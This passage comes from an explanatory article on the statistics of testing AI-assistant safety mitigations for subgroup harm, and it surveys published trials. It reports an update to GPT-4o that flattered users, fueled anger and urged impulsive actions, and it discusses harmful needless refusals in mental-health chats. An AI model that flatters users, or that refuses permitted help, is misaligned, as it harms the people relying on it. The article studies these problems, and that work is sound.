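| Train on two-thirds, test on one-third | 5.1% | 0.0% | 45% | 41% |
| Sequential | 4.7% | 0.03% | 63% | 65% |
| Cross-fitting | 8.4% | 0.8% | 81% | 84% |

Repeated cross-fitting had nearly twice the power of a plain split and produced few false findings. The researchers don't expect it to do so well in general, because in this design machine learning can easily learn that there is no effect.

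He and Yan keep ordinary cross-fitting but compare the result with a simulated distribution instead of a normal one. They simulate the chance patterns that choose the rankings together with those that evaluate them. In their simulations, this brought the false-finding rate back to between 4.5% and 5.1% and took a few milliseconds. They also show that their one-trait model is a counterexample to a theorem in Imai and Li's *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), which says that the cross-fitted estimate is approximately normal. In practice, the false-finding rate can be too low as well as too high. In simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues, Imai and Li's procedure gave false findings only 0.4% of the time.

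Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves that averages over many splits are approximately normal as long as the trained model converges to some limit, even a wrong one. But Fava warns that ordinary intervals can be too narrow in some cases where the model converges to a constant, as it does when a mitigation affects everyone equally.

Repeating the split also reduces the bias from choosing among random seeds. An analyst who tries five seeds and keeps the most striking result is searching again, perhaps without noticing. In the simulations for the reply, where the true difference was zero, this raised Imai and Li's single-split estimate to 0.14 on average, but raised the median of 100 splits to only 0.03.

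Cross-fitting recovers statistical power to show that the model's ranking reflects real differences in how users respond. It doesn't produce a confidence interval for the coefficient on long-term illness, and the groups it tests may be hard to describe, because a slightly different model ranks the users in each fold.

### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage corrects exaggeration by pulling each group's estimate toward the average effect. If true effects vary between groups with standard deviation s, and an estimate has standard error σ, the best linear correction multiplies the group's distance from the average by s²/(s² + σ²). In the example with 50 equal groups, σ is 0.039 points. If s is 0.02 points, the factor is 0.21, and an apparent harm of 0.087 points becomes 0.018. The analyst can estimate s² by subtracting σ² from the observed variance of the estimates.

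Shrinkage improves average accuracy across the groups, but a safety team also needs to detect serious harm to a single group. If the mitigation badly harms one small group and doesn't affect the other 49, s will be small and the formula will pull that group's estimate toward zero, reducing the real harm it shows along with the noise. The team should also look at the unshrunk estimate and its interval.

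### A test for bias in a model's predictions about a group

Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, apply shrinkage to a related problem. A company may already have a model that predicts the treatment's effect on each user, and want to know if the predictions are right on average for users in one country or age band. The paper defines group bias as the average predicted effect in the group minus the group's true average effect. The analyst estimates the true average effect from a randomized test and subtracts it from the average prediction to get the estimated bias. The analyst then computes the standard error by resampling users, and reports bias when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, with a Bonferroni correction if there are several groups.

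For risk ratios, the method also weights each user's predicted ratio by the user's baseline risk, because a plain average of the ratios can differ from the group's actual ratio. Suppose a mitigation triples a 1% risk for half of a group and leaves a 3% risk unchanged for the rest. The average ratio is 2, but the group's risk rises from 2% to 3%, a ratio of 1.5.

Persson and colleagues subtract only a fraction of the estimated bias from each prediction, because subtracting all of it would add noise in small groups. The fraction is b²/(σ² + b²), where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. For a bias of one point, the fraction is 0.8 if the standard error is half a point and 0.2 if it is two points. Since b is unknown, they estimate the fraction from the resampled data.

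One test of the method used a Booking.com experiment that offered a free benefit in a random half of 37 million browsing sessions. The model came from an identical experiment a year earlier, and the groups were countries. The model's predicted effects varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. The estimated bias ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured effects for the smallest countries, but stayed within ±1 for the five largest. Some of that spread must be noise in the small countries' measured effects, and would appear even with a perfect model. On held-out data, every version of the correction cut the largest positive bias from more than four standard deviations to just over one. Subtracting the full estimate worsened the largest negative bias by nearly one standard deviation, but the shrunken corrections avoided this.

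The correction can make individual decisions worse. On Criteo's advertising data, using the corrected predictions to choose whom to target lowered estimated profit, and lowered it most when the analyst subtracted the full bias. The researchers also stress that a company must check the corrected model on new or held-out data, because the correction will always look successful on the data used to compute it.

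For the cautious answers, this test could reveal that a Lasso had wrongly dropped long-term illness from the model. It would not solve the shortage of data, though. If the model predicts no effect on a group, testing for group bias is the same as testing whether the group's measured effect is zero, so it needs just as many users.

### Groups named in advance and groups found by searching

Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to register subgroups before a trial. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept the reason for this rule but object that analyzing only registered groups loses much of what researchers could learn from large datasets. They reviewed 189 experiments in leading economics journals and found that 40% reported at least one subgroup analysis.

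A company can do both. Before testing the cautious answers, it could name a handful of groups they might plausibly harm, such as people with a long-term illness, and test those groups on all the data. Each named group gets an ordinary interval, corrected for the number of groups, which can also limit how large an undetected harm could be. Suppose the company names one group, with 15,700 members in each arm, and measures a rate of 0.15% in both arms. The 95% interval for the difference is then ±0.086 percentage points, which rules out a doubling of the risk but not a 50% increase.

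Finding a subgroup by searching the full data supports only a hypothesis that it responds differently. Sechidis and colleagues describe a workflow for drug trials that treats such findings as hypotheses. It first uses a single test to check whether the treatment effect varies at all, then ranks traits by how strongly they seem to modify the effect, with no cutoff. Specialists weigh the ranking against outside evidence and biological plausibility. The workflow continues even if the first test finds nothing, because the test may lack the power to detect real variation.

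The most convincing check on a discovered group is a second experiment that enrolls only its members. For the doubled risk in 1% of users, this takes about 31,400 people instead of more than three million, and it tests only one hypothesis. But the company should not base the sample size on the first estimate, which may be too high. If the search suggested that the risk had tripled, the usual formula would give about 5,200 people per arm. If the risk had really only doubled, an experiment of that size would have a 37% chance of detecting the increase, and the company might wrongly conclude that the first finding was a fluke.

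A second experiment also gives some people a version that the company has reason to think may hurt them. The company could instead test a revised mitigation against the old version in this group, such as a mitigation that still answers practical questions about a dose. That would show whether the revision is better for the group than the old version, but not whether the original mitigation had harmed them.

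## What it means to say that a mitigation harms someone

Suppose a second experiment confirms that the cautious answers raise the rate of bad endings among users with a long-term illness. The company can then say that the mitigation harms this group on average. Saying that it harms some individuals is a different claim, and saying that it harmed a particular user who complained is a third. An A/B test can establish the average effect, but it can only set limits on how many individuals the mitigation harms, and it usually can't show what caused one person's bad ending.

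### How many people a mitigation could harm

Suppose 10% of control users and 9% of treated users have a bad ending. Every user belongs to one of four types, although nobody can see which.

| Type of user | Ending under control | Ending under treatment | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Bad | Good | s |
| Harmed | Good | Bad | h |
| Bad either way | Bad | Bad | a |
| Good either way | Good | Good | the rest |

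The control rate gives s + a = 10%, and the treatment rate gives h + a = 9%, so s − h = 1% whatever a is. Since no share can be negative, a is between 0% and 9%. The share of users the mitigation harms can therefore be anywhere from 0% (if a is 9%) to 9% (if a is 0%). The share it helps is always one percentage point larger, so it is between 1% and 10%. A larger test would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't narrow these ranges.

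Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls h the fraction negatively affected. He proves that even unlimited data can't determine it, unless the recorded traits predict the outcome perfectly in at least one arm. He also derives the narrowest range that the data support without further assumptions. Among users with the same traits, whose rates of bad endings are μ1 under treatment and μ0 under control, the share harmed is at least μ1 − μ0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of μ1 and 1 − μ0. Averaging these limits over all users gives the range for the whole test.

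In the earlier table of 100,000 users, the rate was 2.5% in both arms, so without data on users' traits we can only conclude that the mitigation harmed between 0% and 2.5% of them. Among users with a long-term illness, the rate rose from 2% to 3%, so the mitigation harmed at least 1% of that group. The group is half of all users, which raises the overall lower limit to 0.5%. The group's CATE already showed this harm.

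Let μ0 and μ1 be the rates of serious harm without and with the mitigation. User traits lower the upper limit on the share of users the mitigation harms only if they identify users for whom μ0 and μ1 add up to more than 100%. Suppose the overall rates of 10% and 9% came entirely from an eighth of users, whose rates were 80% and 72%. The mitigation could then harm at most 20% of that eighth, or 2.5% of all users instead of 9%. Few developers can predict serious harm well enough to identify such a group.

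Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counseling for unemployed people. Replacing private counseling with public counseling slightly raised the average rate of finding work within six months. When the analysis ignored people's traits, the results were consistent with the change harming nobody. When it included traits, the lower limit on the share of people harmed and its confidence interval were above zero, so the change must have harmed some people.

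Chance differences between small groups can produce a false lower limit. In the earlier example with 50 equal groups and no true effect, counting only the groups that appear worse off would give an average lower limit of about 0.016%, wrongly implying that the mitigation harmed at least one user in 6,400. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that finer groups never widen the true range and that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the narrowest range. They form the groups with separate data, as in sample splitting.

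### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds an assumption about the correlation between a user's two potential outcomes. The correlation is often plausibly zero or positive, because a person in poor health tends to do worse under either version. If so, the share harmed is at most (1 − μ0) × μ1. With rates of 10% and 9%, this limit is 8.1%, only slightly below the 9% limit without the assumption. The assumption helps much more with common outcomes. If both rates are 50%, it lowers the limit from 50% to 25%. Assuming an upper limit on the correlation gives a minimum share harmed. If the correlation is at most 0.5, a mitigation that cuts the rate from 10% to 9% must harm at least 3.8% of users.

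Several experiments together can identify the share harmed exactly, under an assumption that Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, set out. Let u be the chance of a bad ending under treatment for users who would have been fine under control, and v the same chance for users who would not. The assumption is that u and v are the same in every experiment. Suppose a second country has rates of 20% under control and 16% under treatment. Then

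0.9u + 0.1v = 0.09

0.8u + 0.2v = 0.16

The solution is u = 0.02 and v = 0.72, so in the first country the mitigation harms 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of users and helps 2.8%. The answer is sensitive to error. If the second country's treatment rate were 17%, the share harmed in the first would be 0.9%. The assumption would also fail if more users in one country had a long-term illness and the illness changed how people respond to caution. With three or more experiments, an analyst can partly test the assumption.

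Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study how the harm comes about. The cautious answers might harm a user directly by withholding a dose, but help the same user indirectly by leading them to call a friend. If these effects cancel, the user is no worse off overall, but the company could still improve the mitigation by supplying the dose. The method gives a range for the harm through each path. Besides randomization, it requires that nothing unrecorded affects both whether users call a friend and how they fare.

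### Whether the mitigation caused one person's bad ending

A treated user who has a bad ending may ask whether the cautious answers caused it. The mitigation harmed a share h/μ1 of treated users with bad endings. If the bad-ending rate is 10% without the mitigation and 9% with it, h could be anywhere from 0% to 9%, so this share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The test is more informative when the mitigation raises the risk. Among users with a long-term illness, the rate rose from 2% to 3%, so at least a third of the treated group's bad endings would not have happened under control. In general, this minimum share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the treatment rate divided by the control rate. *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes* (2024) points out that a ratio above 2 makes it more likely than not that the treatment caused the outcome. Applying this to one user assumes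 that the group's data describe that user, which is doubtful if their situation was unusual in ways the company did not record.

### Whether unobservable harm should affect decisions

Some statisticians want decisions to take account of individual harm even though nobody can observe it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret "do no harm" as meaning that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If a bad ending that the mitigation causes counts w times as much as one it prevents, the net benefit is

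s − wh = 1% − (w − 1)h

With equal weights, h doesn't affect the decision, and the mitigation is worth adopting. If w is 2, it is worth adopting only if h is below 1%, but the test results are consistent with any value up to 9%. The test results are enough to make the decision only if w is below about 1.1.

Critics object to the whole approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" and argue for judging decisions by the outcomes that actually follow. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that putting extra weight on harm can lead to choosing a gun with a one-in-six chance of death over one with a one-in-seven chance. The same can happen with the cautious answers. If a user's two outcomes are independent, the mitigation harms 8.1% of users and helps 9.1%, so giving harm a weight of 2 leads to choosing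 the version without the mitigation, which has more bad endings.

The approach can also rank options in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented tuberculosis example that compares treatments by whether they leave more patients better off or worse off. By this measure, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A company comparing three versions of an assistant could face the same problem.

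In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that these preferences are consistent if they apply to both potential outcomes together, not only to the one that occurs. They apply the roulette numbers to cash bail, which would prevent rearrest for 14% of defendants and cause it for 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it. They accept that rankings can still be circular when a choice depends on which options are available.

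The disagreement may not matter often in practice. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. The case for extra weight also seems weaker for an AI assistant than for a doctor, because it relies on a difference between acting and leaving things alone, and the company supplies both versions of the assistant.

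### When outcomes conflict

A mitigation can reduce one harm and increase another. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) describes a trial of the drug Xigris in 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. The drug lowered the rate of death within 28 days by six percentage points, from 31%, but raised the rate of serious bleeding by 1.5 points. On those figures, the drug was worth using unless one bleed counted as much as four deaths. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 as evidence of adverse effects grew.

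Cautious answering leads to fewer dangerous answers but also to refusals of useful help. The next table uses invented effects per 10,000 users. The net columns count a refusal as 1 and a dangerous answer as 1, 5 or 20, so a positive number means the group is worse off.

| Users | Dangerous answers | Useful help refused | Net, weight 1 | Net, weight 5 | Net, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term illness | −30 | +40 | +10 | −110 | −560 |
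| Long-term illness | −20 | +200 | +180 | +100 | −200 |

The mitigation harms both groups if a dangerous answer counts for less than 1.3 refusals, helps both if it counts for more than 10, and helps one group while harming the other in between. An analyst should therefore estimate the effect on each outcome separately and apply the weights afterward, so that others can see which weights change the conclusion. A large weight also multiplies the noise. If the estimated change in dangerous answers has a standard error of 5, a weight of 20 raises that to 100, and the −200 in the last column is then barely distinguishable from zero.

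People may disagree about the weights. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 people who use AI for mental health support and 21 professionals to rate refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, but the survey was so small that this gap could easily be chance. Across both groups, people rated the long-term impact of refusals (4.07) higher than the short-term impact (3.49), so the length of the test could matter too.

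Earlier work often measured only needless refusals or only harmful compliance, while *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits models for both. In mental health conversations, a refusal can itself do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who experienced abrupt refusals as rejection. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors have worked for Microsoft, argues that refusing to engage with people in crisis wastes a chance to help them.

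For some behaviors, nobody knows whether more or less is better. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts with 17 chatbots. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, which the simulated user kept declining. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of 10 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. But after the user changed the subject, Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. A test that counted only referrals would rank these models differently from one that counted questions about safety.

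Better design can also improve the trade-off. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that refusals informed by psychology scored higher on several aspects of quality, but warns that badly calibrated ones could still escalate distress or give false reassurance.

### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

Suppose a mitigation raises the rate of bad endings in a group from 2% to 2.5%, and the test includes 5,000 members of the group in each arm. The estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the test has only a 39% chance of detecting the harm. In about six out of ten such tests, the company could truthfully report "no significant harm" from a mitigation that gives one more person in 200 a bad ending. A smaller test would be even more likely to miss the harm.

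A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that a mitigation increases harm by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin, unless the data rule this out. The company sets the margin before the test, and the mitigation usually passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points and the estimated increase is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.75. The increase is not significant, but the mitigation fails the test because the interval extends above 0.5.

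If the mitigation has no effect, the company needs about 12,300 group members per arm for an 80% chance of passing. For a harm that affects 0.15% of users, ruling out a doubling takes about 10,500 per arm, and ruling out a one-tenth increase takes more than a million. To show that none of ten separate groups exceeds the margin, the company needs every group to pass, so it doesn't have to correct for multiple testing. But if each group has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% takes about twice as many users.

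Choosing the non-inferiority margin is a value judgment, and a mitigation can pass the test while causing a statistically significant harm smaller than the margin. The test also checks only the group's average. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) notes that doctors often accept a second treatment as a standard of care because trials found it non-inferior to the first, even though it may harm some patients whom the first would have helped.

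### Arguments over targeting

The company could give the cautious answers only to users it expects them to help. In the table of 100,000 users, giving cautious answers to everyone prevents no bad endings on balance, while giving them only to users without a long-term illness prevents 500. Giving everyone the same version treats users alike but leaves one group worse off. Persson and colleagues cite research showing that rules designed to promote equity can leave some people worse off, and nobody better off, than rules that maximize benefit.

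Targeting doesn't remove individual harm. By Kallus's formula, even the best rule based on illness could give up to 2% of users the version that is worse for them. Wu, Jiang and Luo propose capping the share harmed, but a cap based on the worst case can be very strict. Among users without a long-term illness, the mitigation could harm up to 2% of the group, which is 1% of all users. A cap of 0.5% would stop the company from giving the mitigation to the whole group, even though it lowers the group's rate of bad endings by a third.

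One objection to targeting is that it relies on sensitive traits. To spare users with a long-term illness, the company must infer their health from past conversations and let that inference change what the assistant tells them. Persson and colleagues point out that group traits are often unavailable for privacy or legal reasons. They also cite a method for correcting the bias that can arise in the estimated effects when noise is added to the data to protect privacy.

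The inference will also be wrong for some people. If it identifies 80% of users with a long-term illness and wrongly flags 10% of the others, targeting prevents 350 bad endings instead of 500. The errors matter more when the harmed group is small. In an earlier example, the mitigation raised the risk by 5 points for 2% of users and lowered it by 0.2 points for everyone else. With the same error rates, 1,600 of every 100,000 users would be flagged correctly and 9,800 wrongly. Targeting would still prevent about 156 bad endings, compared with 96 if everyone got the mitigation. But the mitigation would have helped six in seven of the people excluded from it, and about 20 of those people would have a bad ending as a result.

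Even when the inference is right, one can also object to the unequal treatment. In the table of weights, exempting users with a long-term illness from the mitigation spares them 200 refusals per 10,000 users but exposes them to 20 additional dangerous answers. The company would be making that trade for them, probably without their knowledge. Persson and colleagues suggest that firms may have reason to prefer coarser rules even when they could personalize more finely. They also cite work arguing that personalization and fairness need not conflict.

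Some of these problems arise because the company guesses what a user needs from stored traits. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed favored working out a user's intent with the user. For example, the assistant could ask a frightened user what they want to know about a dose before deciding whether to withhold the dose. This would apply the same rule to everyone and require no health history. But some users in danger would give misleading answers, so the company would have to test it as a new mitigation.

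## What experiments with AI assistants have found

### A favorable A/B test of a harmful update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

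OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), and its A/B tests had no signal that would have shown the behavior in enough detail. A better estimator would not have solved this problem, because it cannot detect harm in an outcome that nobody measured. A CATE model fitted to the thumbs-up ratings would have predicted which users liked the update most. If the assistant had praised a plan that a user made in anger, the model could easily have ranked that user near the top of those it predicted would benefit.

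The ratings were also a weak test because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's training signals. The A/B test therefore relied partly on a measure that training had raised.

A later set of experiments shows that what users prefer can diverge widely from what benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of one model. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best.

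In a separate three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. A company that ran only the first experiment would have shipped the sycophantic version, but in this trial its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with other people. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory.

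After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers may notice problems that no metric covers, but an opt-in phase has no randomized control group, so it cannot show how large an effect is or which users experience it.

### Sycophancy in the GPT-5 tests

By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users with gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, than with the most recent GPT-4o. The offline sycophancy score fell by a similar 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

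The reductions are large, but OpenAI calls the live measurement preliminary and gives no uncertainty intervals or baseline rates. Without the baseline rates, readers can't tell how much sycophancy remained. A 69% reduction would leave 3.1% of responses sycophantic if the baseline were 10%, and about 0.3% if it were 1%.

The two percentages are also too little to establish that paid users benefited more. Suppose that 5% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic in both groups. The new rates would be 1.55% for free users and 1.25% for paid users. The shares that remain, 0.31 and 0.25, differ by a factor of 1.24. If r is the rate in a cell, the logarithm of an estimated rate has a variance of about (1 − r)/(rn), where n is the number of responses. An 80% chance of detecting the difference therefore requires

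n = 7.85 × [(1 − r₁)/r₁ + … + (1 − r₄)/r₄] / (ln 1.24)²

The four cells are free and paid users with the old and new models. The bracket adds up to about 180, so the comparison requires roughly 31,000 independently sampled, correctly labeled responses per cell. With a 1% baseline, it would require about 156,000. Comparing the reductions in percentage points, 3.45 and 3.75, would require about 107,000 per cell at the 5% baseline. If OpenAI had labeled 1,000 responses per cell, the 95% interval around the 69% reduction would have run from about 46% to 82%, which includes 75%.

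OpenAI sampled responses instead of users, so a person who sends a hundred messages a day counts far more than one who sends two, and several responses from one person are not independent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The test also measured the assistant's behavior, which may or may not have affected users.

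The experimental evidence on the October 2025 distress update is even weaker. OpenAI published evaluations comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, and it describes tracking performance before and after deployment. A comparison over time can mix the effect of an update with changes in who is using the product and what they are going through.

Other developers have published fuller results for changes that are not safety mitigations. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a support assistant with 1,328 control and 1,346 treatment users. The share of turns in which the assistant routed a user to a human agent on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% (95% interval for the change, −4.1 to −0.9 percentage points). Offers to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%.

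Readers can use such figures to check the conclusions. The developers take the roughly steady rate of actual handoffs to humans, 8.56% and 8.20%, as evidence that the assistant was not withholding help. If each user counts once, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a fall as large as 2.5 points. A fall that large would mean that more than a quarter of the people who used to reach a human no longer did.

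### Trials of mitigations

One of the most useful published tests of a safety mitigation predates today's assistants. Koko is an app where people describe stressful situations, other users reply, and a simple bot guides the exchange. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports a 2017 trial that used Koko's ordinary A/B testing tool to randomize 39,450 new users.

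Classifiers checked each post for signs of a crisis, and human moderators reviewed the uncertain cases. Flagged users in both arms saw a list of crisis services. Users in the treatment arm were then asked how likely they were to use one. Those who answered anything less than "very likely" could read short messages about common fears, such as a call bringing the police.

This is the kind of triggered analysis that would suit the cautious answers. The classifiers ran in both arms, and the two versions were identical until the first flag. They flagged 775 treated users and 805 control users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several hours later, the app asked the flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of treated users and 39.8% of control users said yes, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 16.7).

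Only 652 of the 1,580 flagged users replied, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%). If everyone who didn't reply is counted as not having used a service, the rates are 20.5% and 16.1%. The trial also relied on users' own reports of whether they sought help within a day, so it supports the claim that the messages got more people to use crisis services but doesn't show that they prevented harm.

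About a third of flagged users told the app that they were not in a crisis themselves. Yet more than 40% of these users who later replied reported using crisis services, about the same share as everyone else. The researchers had decided in advance to keep all flagged users in the analysis. This kept the groups comparable, because fear of the police might lead someone to deny a crisis, and the treatment was meant to reduce that fear.

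Jaroszewski and colleagues checked whether the effect differed by suicidal thoughts, suicide plans, past attempts, risk level, or type of crisis. They found no differences, but caution that the trial had little power to detect them. With 652 replies split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has a standard error of about 7.8 points. Even if the whole benefit had gone to one group, with an effect of 18 points there and none in the other, the trial would have missed the difference about a third of the time.

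In the same trial, 69.0% of treated users who said they were "very likely" to use a service did so, compared with 43.3% of the rest. The app never asked control users that question, so the messages' effect on the reluctant users they were written for is unknown. Reluctance is common. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 70% of people who take a self-test on a Dutch helpline's website score high for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In their own trial of a similar intervention, they named men and middle-aged people in advance as groups of interest.

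A school experiment tested how guardrails on a language model affect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with ordinary materials. GPT Base resembled the standard ChatGPT interface, while GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base raised performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor raised it by 127%. When the researchers took the assistants away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had an assistant. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. The comparison between the two versions is a randomized test of a mitigation, but it can't separate the effect of teachers' input from the effect of refusing to give answers. Practice scores alone would have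 made GPT Base look like a clear improvement on no assistant, much as the ratings did for GPT-4o.

### Trials of using an assistant

Other experiments randomize whether or how people use an assistant. They can show the benefits and harms that a mitigation might affect, but not whether any particular mitigation works.

In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), MIT and OpenAI recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers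 note that holidays or the season could explain this.

The published comparisons between groups are not purely randomized either. The researchers report that people with the engaging voice ended up less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. They adjusted these figures for the time people spent with the chatbot each day, but the assigned version had affected that time. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.16. The adjusted figures therefore compare people who used different versions for equal lengths of time.

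An identity from linear regression shows how much this matters:

unadjusted difference = adjusted difference + coefficient on daily minutes × difference in daily minutes

Longer use was associated with greater dependence (coefficient 0.10). If that coefficient is per minute and the other controls are balanced between groups, the unadjusted difference in dependence is −0.11 + 0.10 × 1.81, or about +0.07. The same calculation changes the difference in loneliness from −0.03 to about +0.02. On these figures, the engaging voice's apparent advantages disappear when the comparison includes the extra use it caused. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, summarizes the finding as voice mode making no difference.

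Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. For example, a person whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Fang and colleagues also found that, among heavy users, those who used the neutral voice socialized less than those who used text. But daily use took place during the trial, so this difference isn't an effect conditional on a trait people had before assignment.

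In a more recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028), and that group also met more people in person. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered.

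The average effect is uncertain. The researchers had planned for effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045, so estimates that reach significance in a trial like this tend to be too large. Missing answers are a greater concern. In the fourteen-day group, which had an $80 bonus at stake, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Lee bounds would remove about 14% of the fourteen-day completers. If scores are roughly normal, removing the loneliest or the least lonely would lower or raise that group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, well over twice the estimated effect. Accounting for loneliness at the start would narrow the range. The researchers also weighted the people who stayed by the inverse of their estimated chance of staying and got similar results, but this method works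 only if the recorded traits explain who left.

Access to an assistant built for mental health had a larger and apparently beneficial effect. Mindsurf is a Mexican app that combines an AI conversational agent with exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, offered it free to a random half of 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress. Over six months, the mental health of women offered the app improved by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the control group. The share of women with at least moderate depression was 50% with access and 62% without.

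A company that judged Mindsurf by engagement would have concluded that it was failing, because use dropped from 82% of the treatment group in the first week to about 10% by the end. The benefits lasted despite this drop. After three months, the researchers randomly extended access for half of the group, which raised total use by 39% but brought no further improvement. The experiment provides little evidence about Mindsurf's safeguards, which include a separate system that detects signs of acute distress, because everyone with access had them.

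Researchers have also tested whether chatbots can reduce harmful behavior. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people whose comments had been removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot about it. About 12% responded. They assigned 893 people to one of five versions of the chatbot or to a control group that agreed to take part but had no conversation. About 21% of participants reflected on their own behavior to some degree, but none of the versions significantly changed how toxic their comments were in the following month.

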